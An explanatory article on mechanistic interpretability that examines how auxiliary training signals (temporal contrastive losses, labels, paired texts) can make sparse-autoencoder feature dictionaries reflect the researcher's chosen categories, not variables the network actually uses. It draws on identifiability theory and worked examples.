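# How auxiliary training signals can impose the researcher's categories on learned feature dictionaries

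## Feature dictionaries and the extra signals used to guide them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a learned list of directions that splits the network's internal numbers into parts a person can hope to name, such as "Korean text" or "female first names". Since 2025, several research groups have used outside information, such as word order or human labels, to guide how these dictionaries are learned. The guided dictionaries often look tidier, but some of the tidiness may come from the outside information. A researcher who finds a "legal text" part in the network may therefore only be recovering a category introduced during training.

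### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. The *activation* is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, that vector has 2,304 entries.

Examining neurons one at a time reveals little about what an activation represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) and only a few features are present at any moment.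 If they are right, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to find that list.

The usual tool for the job is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), itself a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds an offset b and applies a function σ that leaves most entries at zero. The result is the code f, which has one number for each *latent*, the unit of the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each latent's value fᵢ by that latent's direction dᵢ (a column of D), then adds up the products and a second offset c to get x̂, an approximation of x. There are usually far more latents than entries in x. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

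Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that use many latents, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Researchers often report the error as *explained variance*, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' total variance. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation.

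The early SAEs used the L1 norm for S, which is the sum of the latents' values. Counting the active latents would be more natural, but a count gives no gradient to train on. L1 does, but it also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. For example, if a latent has a direction of length one and a true value of 1, minimising (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the latent's value is 0.8. Halving every value and doubling the length of every direction would also halve the penalty without changing x̂ or making fewer latents active, so these SAEs fix the length of every direction at one.

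The TopK rule drops the penalty. For each token, the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so every token gets the same number of latents. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n·k largest values across a batch of n tokens. If k is 2, and one token has candidate values 5, 4 and 3 while another has 1, 0.5 and 0.2, TopK keeps 5, 4, 1 and 0.5, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's code does not depend on the rest of the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80.

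This loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can still serve as an independent check. They also chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features "which the model itself cannot access". They leave open whether features are real constituents of a network or just a convenient description.

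### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability. Suppose the activation at a comma is p + q, where p is a direction for punctuation in general, q is a direction for whatever is specific to commas, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. A dictionary with separate latents for p and q incurs an L1 penalty of 2 at every comma. A dictionary with a single latent along p + q incurs a penalty of about 1.41, and under TopK it uses one active latent instead of two. Given enough latents, training tends to produce separate latents for commas, question marks and full stops, and none for punctuation in general.

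Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discuss this *feature splitting* and a subtler fault, *absorption*, in which the general latent survives but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in the 300-latent dictionary was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. The corresponding latent in the 1,000-latent dictionary did not activate on "Lily", because a separate latent covered that name.

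Their remedy borrows its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and has the first m₁ of them reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂(m)‖²

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. To see why this brings general concepts back, imagine that the innermost dictionary has room for just one punctuation latent, and that commas, question marks and full stops are equally common. A latent pointing at the average of the three leaves a total squared error of 2 over one example of each. A latent pointing at commas leaves 3. So the general direction gets the early place and the specifics come later.

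Nesting makes reconstruction slightly worse. It also assumes that features form a hierarchy, although it uses no information from outside the activations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

### Why researchers add a signal

Complaints about plain dictionaries are fairly consistent. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) object that too many latents respond to particular tokens or local patterns, such as "Sentence endings or periods", and too few to what a passage is about. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from the concepts a user wants to find, and observe that a plain SAE often spreads one concept over several latents and mixes unrelated concepts in a single latent. Dictionaries also vary between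 runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two large dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their latents.

When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, such as the topic of a passage, the network may have a neat variable for it that the dictionary failed to find, or it may have no such variable. Bhalla and colleagues consider both possibilities and think the first more plausible, because meaning in human language persists over a stretch of text while syntax changes from word to word. That argument is reasonable for language but weaker for the network, which could represent the topic in scattered pieces, or represent it without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats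 the general difficulty as a question of ontology, because several descriptions of a mechanism can fit the same causal observations and the choice among them is partly the researcher's.

A *guided dictionary* builds some of that choice into the training. The general form is

L = reconstruction error + λ·sparsity + α·A

where A is a term computed from something other than the activations, and α is its weight. Setting α to zero gives back the plain dictionary. (TopK and BatchTopK SAEs already carry a small extra term that revives latents which have stopped being active. It uses only the activations, so it is not an *auxiliary signal* in the sense that matters here.)

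Bhalla and colleagues use the order of the tokens as the extra signal. They set aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and add a *contrastive loss*, which trains these latents to have similar codes for neighbouring tokens in one text and different codes for tokens from different texts. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a plant-biology latent that stays active throughout lowers the loss, whereas a plural-noun latent that is active only at "plants" does not. Deciding beforehand which latents should carry temporal information introduces what Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) call "experimenter bias" in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*.

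**Labels.** Yang and colleagues first fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to answer questions about invented people. They reserve one latent for each of six relations, such as a person's university, and call these latents slots. The main part of A is an ordinary classification loss. For example, it is low when the university slot is the most active slot on questions about universities. Two other terms discourage the unreserved latents from carrying the same information and train the slots to carry enough information to predict the answer.

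**Pairs.** Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the difference between the activations of two texts, with no extra term. For example, the texts might be "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both and cancel out, leaving colour, texture and the opening adjective. Nobody has to label what changed, and the paper proves that the method recovers the changing concepts under stated assumptions about the pairs. But a concept that never changes within a pair cannot enter the dictionary, so the choice of pairs selects the concepts, as the extra term does in other methods.

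### Decodable, tracked, used

Discussions of dictionaries tend to conflate three claims about a variable such as topic or tense. The first is that the variable is *decodable*, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations. The standard test is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the variable from activations (or from latents). The second is that a latent *tracks* the variable, meaning that the latent's value rises and falls with it. The third is that the network *uses* the variable in its later computation, and testing this requires an intervention. In an *ablation*, researchers remove one latent's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation and measure how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of dᵢ to the activation and check whether the output changes as the latent's label would lead them to expect.

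In practice, absorption can leave a variable decodable even though no single latent tracks it. For example, a probe may well recover that Lily is a female name while the female-names latent is zero.

A variable can also be decodable without being useful for the network's task, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one encoder, where guessing would give 50%, and 82.9% on the same encoder trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because in a separate comparison, replacing these with random starting vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from about 82% to 61%. These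 were small networks of an older design, but the explanation carries over easily enough to a modern language model, and Barez and colleagues give the same warning about "leftover" information that later layers never use.

An *imposed latent* is a latent that exists because the auxiliary signal rewards it and that does not correspond to a variable the network uses. It can still do well on the other two criteria.

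Suppose a network's activations have three orthogonal parts: a grammar part g, which encodes whether a noun should come next; a part for the identity of the current word; and a faint trace t, which is present only in legal text. The next layer uses only g. A plain dictionary will probably ignore t, because t adds so little to the reconstruction error. If a researcher adds a label for legal text, or a reward for staying active across neighbouring tokens, the dictionary learns a latent with direction t that is active throughout legal text and nowhere else. A probe detects legal text with perfect accuracy, and any annotator could easily name the latent. But ablating the latent or steering with it does not change the output at all, because neither affects g.

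In practice, legal prose may be heavy on nouns, so the learned direction could also pick up some grammar, say 0.98t + 0.2g. Removing the latent when its value is 1 then shifts g by 0.2. The output changes and the network appears to use the topic, even though the whole effect comes from grammar. Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for specificity, meaning that an intervention's effect should match the concept the latent supposedly stands for. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an ablation may change nothing only because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

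Yang and colleagues write that their slots show that information about relations can be read from GPT-2. They add that the one-to-one match between slots and relations results from the supervised training and need not reflect how GPT-2 itself represents relations.

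## How an auxiliary signal decides which features are found

Even a dictionary trained without an auxiliary signal rests on assumptions. Some assumption is unavoidable, because many different sets of latent variables usually fit the same data equally well. An auxiliary signal adds another assumption or overrides an existing one.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

The argument comes from research on *disentanglement*, the attempt to train models whose latent variables each match one factor behind the data, such as the position or the colour of an object in an image. Suppose there are two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and some function g turns them into an image. Now rotate the factors through 45 degrees:

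z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard normals, because rotating this distribution leaves it unchanged. A second function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images with the same frequencies. If z₁ is position and z₂ is colour, each of the new variables is an even mixture of the two. Someone who has only the images can't tell which pair of variables produced them.

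The same problem arises with distributions that aren't round. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every variable with every other and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many samples, so more data would not help. A method therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the data must have structure that fits that bias.

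Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Several of the methods add a loss term meant to make the latents uncorrelated. As the weight of this term increased, the latents sampled during training generally became less correlated, but their average values, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated. This bears directly on guided dictionaries, because it shows that an added loss term can improve the quantity it measures without improving the one researchers use.

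### How far sparsity helps

The rotation argument, at least in its simple form, does not apply to sparse dictionaries. If only one of two features is present at a time, the code is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two active entries, so a preference for few active latents selects the original axes. Sparsity is the inductive bias, and it works if the network's features are sparse.

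In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every vector a model produces is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that the feature directions are distinct enough that each sum has only one decomposition, and that the features occur in every combination of K with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many active at once on some inputs.

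They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance. This is much more agreement than one might expect from Paulo and Belrose's 30% for two random seeds, though the models and the comparisons differ. It is good evidence that sparse dictionaries are not arbitrary, but some of the agreement could arise because all these dictionaries were trained to be sparse.

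The condition about distinct directions also matters more than it might seem. Imagine a dictionary in the plane with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. It also equals 1 times the first plus about 1.41 times the third. Both codes use two latents and both are exact. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that with some dictionaries two encoders can reach the same accuracy and still disagree about which latents are active. They treat agreement between training runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features, since runs that disagree can't all be right. (Runs that agree could, of course, all be wrong in the same way.)

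### Each encoder presupposes a geometry

Different SAEs make codes sparse in different ways, and each way assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these assumptions from a latent's *receptive field*, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative values to zero, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Under TopK, the region also depends on the other latents' values and consists of wedges that spread out from the origin.

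A latent can match a concept cleanly only if the concept occupies a region whose shape the latent can represent. Suppose a network stores size along a single direction, with small objects at 1, medium at 2 and large at 3. A ReLU latent that is active for medium objects must also be active for small or large ones, because any half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3. TopK's weakness is that it fixes the number of active latents, while some concepts need two dimensions and others fifty.

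Hindupur and colleagues tested both weaknesses on artificial data. In two dimensions, they made clusters of points at different distances from the origin, including some that a straight line could not separate from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that activate the latent with the share of activating points that belong to the concept. A perfect score is 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but never exceeded 0.5 on one that a line could not. In 128 dimensions, they made five clusters whose points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k of 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but too low for the others.

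They then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two assumptions. It measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned points and gives non-zero values, which sum to one, to a varying number of the nearest points. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. On a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, while those of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the most class-specific latents for all ten image classes tested, with perfect scores for a few of them, such as the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

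So a better-matched assumption can uncover structure that a worse one hides. But SpaDE makes assumptions too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that treat concepts as directions, which a code can extend without limit, from those that treat concepts as points, which a code can only average. SpaDE's encoder is of the second kind. It assumes that plain distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can split one concept into over-specialised latents, and they don't claim that it is the best choice in general. The tests on real models are also limited because people supplied the categories, which were parts of speech and image classes. A high F1 score in those tests means that a latent tracks a human category, but does not show whether the network uses it.

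A dictionary can also be designed to have a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE on three image encoders. One type, the H-SAE, has a hierarchy built in. On CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, it had 361 parent latents with 16 children each. For the other types, the researchers built the hierarchy after training by linking latents that tend to be active together. Most of these hierarchies had only two levels.

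The H-SAE did well on the properties its design guarantees, such as an active parent usually having an active child, but very badly on meaning. A child should be more specific than its parent, as "tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis", and this was true of almost none of the pairs. A plain TopK SAE was trained without any hierarchy, yet about a third of its latents formed a graph with a strong ordering from general to specific, although parents and children were seldom active together. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes reduced absorption but learned mostly general latents with no clear ordering. A variant that nests sparsity levels rather than dictionary sizes produced the only hierarchy of any real depth.

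Grandien and colleagues measured specificity by using an encoder to compute how similar a latent's images are, so their scores are not human judgements. The H-SAE result is still a very clear case of imposed structure, because the tree came from the dictionary. By contrast, they found a CLIP latent that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, a category that seems to come from the network. They attribute it to CLIP's captions, in which the word "pool" can mean any of these.

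### Auxiliary variables

Extra information can distinguish the original factors from their rotated versions. Suppose the data generated by z₁ and z₂ come from two recordings. In recording A, z₁ has variance 1 and z₂ has variance 4, and in recording B the variances are swapped. The rotated variables then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in recording A and +1.5 in recording B. A researcher who knows which recording each data point came from, and assumes that the true factors are independent within each recording, can therefore rule out the rotated pair.

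Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method. They cut a time series into segments and train a network to tell, from a single data point, which segment it came from. The last hidden layer provides the features. To do this as well as possible, the network has to compute how much more probable the data point is in one segment than in another. For Gaussian factors with changing variances, the logarithm of that ratio, comparing segment τ with segment 1, is

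log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = −½ Σᵢ (1/σ²ᵢ,τ − 1/σ²ᵢ,₁) zᵢ² + constant

where σ²ᵢ,τ is the variance of factor i in segment τ. The features must therefore contain enough to form all these weighted sums of the zᵢ². If the weights differ enough from segment to segment, the features determine every zᵢ² up to a linear mixture, and standard linear methods can undo that.

The proof assumes that

- the factors are independent of one another;
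- a smooth, invertible function turns them into the data;
- their distributions change between segments in sufficiently different ways;
- the classifier is optimal and has unlimited data.

In the formula, a factor with the same variance in every segment has zero weight. The method therefore recovers the factors whose variance changes over time, and nothing in the training signal leads it to represent the others, even if they are important for some other purpose.

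The learned features also depend on which changes the segments pick up. Hyvärinen and Morioka tried the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine people. They report that a single classifier trained to distinguish all the segments from all the sessions mainly learned artificial differences between the sessions. So they gave each session and each person a separate final layer, which removed any benefit from recognising the session. After that, none of the hidden units seemed to represent artefacts, and the features were better than those of rival methods at distinguishing whether a person was hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting. They could make this correction because they already knew that session differences were a nuisance.

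Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the theory to almost any extra observation, which they call u: a class label, a time index, or the previous data point. Their *identifiable variational autoencoder* (iVAE) is an autoencoder whose latents have a probability distribution that depends on u. The main assumptions are that the latents are independent once u is known, that the function from latents to data never maps different sets of latents to the same point, and that u takes enough values to shift the latents' distributions in enough different ways. With n latents and k adjustable quantities per latent, u needs at least nk + 1 values. For example, if there are five latents whose means and variances both change, u needs at least 11 values. The model then recovers the true latents in most cases, up to their order and a separate rescaling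 of each. But if the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation problem comes back.

On simulated data with five factors and 40 segments, the iVAE's latents had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. This is the best case for an auxiliary signal because the data actually had the structure that using the signal assumes.

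Training can satisfy an auxiliary signal without finding the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues made a data set in which a single observed variable revealed the segment. Time-contrastive learning used that variable to classify the segments accurately and never separated the factors. The iVAE succeeded on this data set, but Kim, Liu and Wei (2022) found in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* that it sometimes learns latents that depend only on u. If the data were brain scans and u were the person's age, such latents would encode only the age. Kim and colleagues proved that when the data are noisy enough, a solution that depends only on u has a lower loss than an informative one.

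A typical guided SAE can't fail in quite the same way, because its encoder receives only the activation, while the iVAE's encoder also receives u. The SAE therefore can't copy in a label that the activation doesn't encode. But it can still pick up a label that the activation encodes only weakly and the later layers don't use, as in the example of legal text.

### Pairs

With pairs, nobody has to name the extra variable. In image recognition, researchers often make two altered versions of the same picture, by cropping it or changing its colours, and train an encoder to give both versions the same code. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what such an encoder recovers. They call the factors that never differ within a pair *content* and those that may differ *style*. The encoder g minimises

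E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the members of a pair, E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how widely they spread. If the code depended on style, the two members would sometimes get different codes and the first term would be above zero. If the code left out some of the content, it would spread less widely than it could. The best code therefore contains all of the content and none of the style, though possibly in a scrambled form.

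The theorem requires a smooth, invertible function from factors to images, identical content in both members of each pair, a nonzero chance that each style factor changes, and a code with as many dimensions as there are content factors. But it allows the factors to depend on one another, unlike the results for auxiliary variables.

That freedom can make a probe for style look successful even though, under the theorem, the ideal code depends on content alone. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content almost perfectly from the learned code, with an R² of about 0.99 (1 is perfect). They could hardly predict style when it was independent of content (R² of 0.07), but when content influenced style, the R² for style rose to 0.80.

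Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a hare, with known positions and colours, and trained encoders that differed only in how they made the pairs. With large crops, the code predicted the background's colour perfectly and the object's position hardly at all (R² of 1.00 and 0.09). With colour changes, the R² for the background's colour fell to 0.01 and the R² for the object's position rose to 0.61. They conclude more generally that the choice of alteration "implicitly determines the content-style partition", where content is whatever the pairs hold fixed.

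Meeting the central condition did not always ensure that a feature was captured, either. The kind of object never changed within a pair, so every encoder should have captured it. But a classifier using the code identified the object only 28% of the time when the encoder was trained with large crops alone, compared with every time when it was trained with small crops and colour changes together. The likely reason is that crops alone leave easier features to match, such as the background's colour, and the code has limited capacity.

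The same reasoning applies to text. Two neighbouring tokens in a passage usually share a topic, but they also share a language, an author, a document format and roughly the same position. A reward for similar codes does not single out the topic from this list. (Sparse Shift Autoencoders do the reverse and keep what differs within a pair.)

### From the data's variables to the network's

All these theorems are about the variables that generated the data. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) notes that their assumptions are typically conditions on the data-generating process. When the data are a network's activations, the generating variables are whatever made one activation differ from another, such as the topic, the author, the previous word, or the length of the text so far. A proof that a method recovers the topic therefore shows that the topic shaped the activations,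 but not that any later layer depends on it.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, provide a partial bridge. They consider a network trained to predict labels, where the labels depend on the generating variables z through a set of weighted sums. If the network's last hidden layer has enough dimensions, its activation at the optimum has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

Here Az is a linear mixture of the generating variables, and it contains exactly what the labels depend on. The remainder, ν(z), lies in directions that the output layer ignores. Training does not constrain it, so it may be zero, noise, or an accurate encoding of something irrelevant to the task. With too few dimensions, the best activation is generally a nonlinear function of z, and this decomposition no longer holds.

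Suppose a network predicts whether a restaurant bill exceeds a budget. The costs of the food and the drinks both generate the data, but the answer depends only on their total. The total has to appear in Az, while the difference between the two costs may or may not appear in ν. If it does, the activations contain both costs, and a suitable auxiliary signal (say, that people order food once and drinks all evening) could help a dictionary recover "food" and "drinks" as separate latents. Both would be true facts about the bill, but adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other would leave the output unchanged, because the output layer uses only the total.

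Zhou and Klindt have a stronger result, under which sparse coding recovers each generating variable individually from Az. It requires the variables to be sparse. It also requires different sparse combinations of them to remain distinguishable in Az, which rules out cases like this one. Where that condition holds, the variables of the data and those of the network correspond much more closely. However, their theorems cover networks at the optimum of a classification task, which does not closely describe a middle layer of a language model.

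### A topic against an operation

A small calculation shows how a signal can decide between two features. Suppose that a network's activation at token t is

xₜ = uₜa + vₜb

where a and b are orthogonal directions of length one. The variable u is the topic. It has variance 1 and changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next. The variable v belongs to some operation the network carries out token by token, such as working out whether a noun comes next. It has variance 2 and a correlation of only 0.1 between neighbouring tokens. The two variables are uncorrelated, both at the same token and between tokens.

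The dictionary has room for one latent, with a direction of length one and a value fₜ equal to the activation's component along that direction. (There is no sparsity rule here, to keep the sums short.) Training maximises

J = Var(f) − α·E[(fₜ − fₜ₋₁)²]

For a single latent of this sort, maximising the variance is the same as minimising the reconstruction error. The second term is the auxiliary signal, which penalises change between neighbouring tokens.

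A variable with variance s² and neighbour correlation ρ has a mean squared change of 2s²(1 − ρ). For the topic this is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, and for the operation it is 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6. So a latent along a scores 1 − 0.2α, and a latent along b scores 2 − 3.6α. If the latent points somewhere in between, at an angle θ from a, its score is the weighted average

J(θ) = cos²θ·(1 − 0.2α) + sin²θ·(2 − 3.6α)

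An average can't exceed the larger of the two scores, so the best latent points along a or along b unless the scores tie. They tie when 1 − 0.2α = 2 − 3.6α, which gives α = 1/3.4, or about 0.29.

With α at 0.2, the operation scores 1.28 and the topic 0.96, so the latent represents the operation. When α rises to 0.4, the operation's score falls to 0.56 and the topic's to 0.92, and the latent switches completely to the topic. The share of variance it explains drops from 67% to 33%. A researcher would see a smooth, easily named topic latent replace one for token-level detail, with somewhat less accurate reconstruction.

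This calculation does not include the later layers, so the activations, α and the resulting latent are the same whether those layers use only v or only u. If they use only v, the plain dictionary had the right feature and the signal replaced it with an imposed latent. If they use only u, the plain dictionary had the wrong feature because of the operation's larger variance, and the signal corrected it.

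Both sides of the argument about guidance therefore have a point. Those who favour a signal can say that a standard SAE is already biased, since it favours high variance and treats the tokens of a text as independent, which they aren't. Those who distrust it can answer that a preference for slow features is just as much a bias as a preference for large ones. Which preference is better depends on how well each fits the variables that the network uses, and those may well differ from layer to layer.

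If the dictionary instead has room for two latents, any two orthogonal latents in the plane of a and b reconstruct the activation perfectly. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't distinguish u and v from their rotated mixtures, as in the argument about position and colour. If the penalty applies only to the first latent, it is smallest when that latent points along a, so any α above zero puts the topic in the first latent and the operation in the second. Both features stay in the dictionary, and reconstruction is still perfect.

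That is the hopeful case for guided dictionaries, but it requires spare latents and can still go wrong. If the later layers use only the sum u + v, the two latents correctly separate a topic from an operation, but neither is the variable the network computes with. A single latent along the sum would score 1.5 − 1.9α, exactly halfway between the other two scores, so no choice of α would favour it.

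## Consistency losses between neighbouring tokens and the shift towards context features

The preference for variables that change slowly is older than language models. In *slow feature analysis*, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, a program searches for functions of a changing signal, such as the pixels of a video, whose outputs vary as little as possible from one moment to the next. Pixel values change quickly while the objects in a scene stay the same for a while, so slow outputs should correspond to objects. A constant output would be the slowest but useless, so the method requires every output to have a variance of one. It also requires the outputs to be uncorrelated with one another.

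Later methods, including time-contrastive learning and contrastive predictive coding (2018), instead avoided constant outputs by comparison. The latter trains a network to distinguish the true continuation of a sequence from false ones. Bhalla and colleagues name both methods as forerunners of their Temporal SAE. They also draw on a 2004 linguistic model in which the words of a document share a topic over long distances, while grammar depends mostly on nearby words.

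### How a Temporal SAE works

Bhalla and colleagues base the method on a simple model of a speaker, in which each token depends on the preceding tokens, on high-level variables h such as meaning and intent, and on low-level variables l such as a word's grammatical gender. They treat the network's activation as an invertible function of h and l. They also assume that h is nearly the same for any two tokens of one text, and that the activation can be reconstructed from h alone to within a small error.

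The dictionary has the same two-part layout. In the main experiments it has about 16,000 latents, with the high-level 20% first and the low-level 80% after them. The reconstruction loss is that of a Matryoshka SAE with two sizes:

L_rec = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖²

where x̂_high uses only the high-level latents and x̂_all uses every latent.

For the contrastive loss, training loads activations in pairs, a token and the token just before it, and shuffles the pairs so that a batch of N pairs mixes many texts. Let zᵢ be the high-level code of the current token in pair i, and zᵢ′ the code of the token before it. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two codes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have no active latent in common. Half of the loss is

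C₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

The fraction acts like the probability of picking the true previous token out of the N candidates in the batch. The other half, C₂, reverses the direction, with the previous token given and the current one to be picked. The full loss is L_rec + α(C₁ + C₂), plus the usual small term that revives inactive latents. All the Temporal SAEs use α = 1.

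In a batch of four pairs, if every token has the same code, every similarity is 1, each fraction is 1/4, and C₁ is log 4, or about 1.39. If each token has exactly the code of its match and shares no latents with the other three candidates, the fraction is e/(e + 3), or about 0.48, and C₁ falls to 0.74. It can't fall further, because latents are never negative and so the similarity is never below 0. The non-matches thus discourage giving every token the same code, much as the variance requirement in slow feature analysis rules out constant features.

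### Results on two models

Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 20 active latents per token. Their Matryoshka SAE has the same 20:80 split but no contrastive loss, so comparing it with the contrastive version shows what that loss adds.

The smoothness score is a latent's largest jump between two consecutive tokens in a text, divided by the change in the model's activation between those tokens, and averaged over texts and the latents active in each. Lower scores mean smoother latents.

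| Model | Dictionary | Explained variance | Jumps, all latents | Jumps, first 20% | Jumps, other 80% | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
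| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

Reconstruction hardly worsens. The label score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from the latent's written description, does not improve.

The smoothness of the dictionary as a whole barely changes. The loss seems mainly to have sorted the latents, putting steady ones in the first group and jumpy ones in the second, much as in the two-latent version of the topic-and-operation example. Luo and colleagues, who measured the two groups again in 2026, call the high-level latents smooth "by design". The smoothness of these latents therefore confirms that the training worked but is little evidence about the network. The effect also depends on the measure. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the amounts of fast and slow variation in each latent, the first groups of the Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs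 scored almost the same (0.75 and 0.77).

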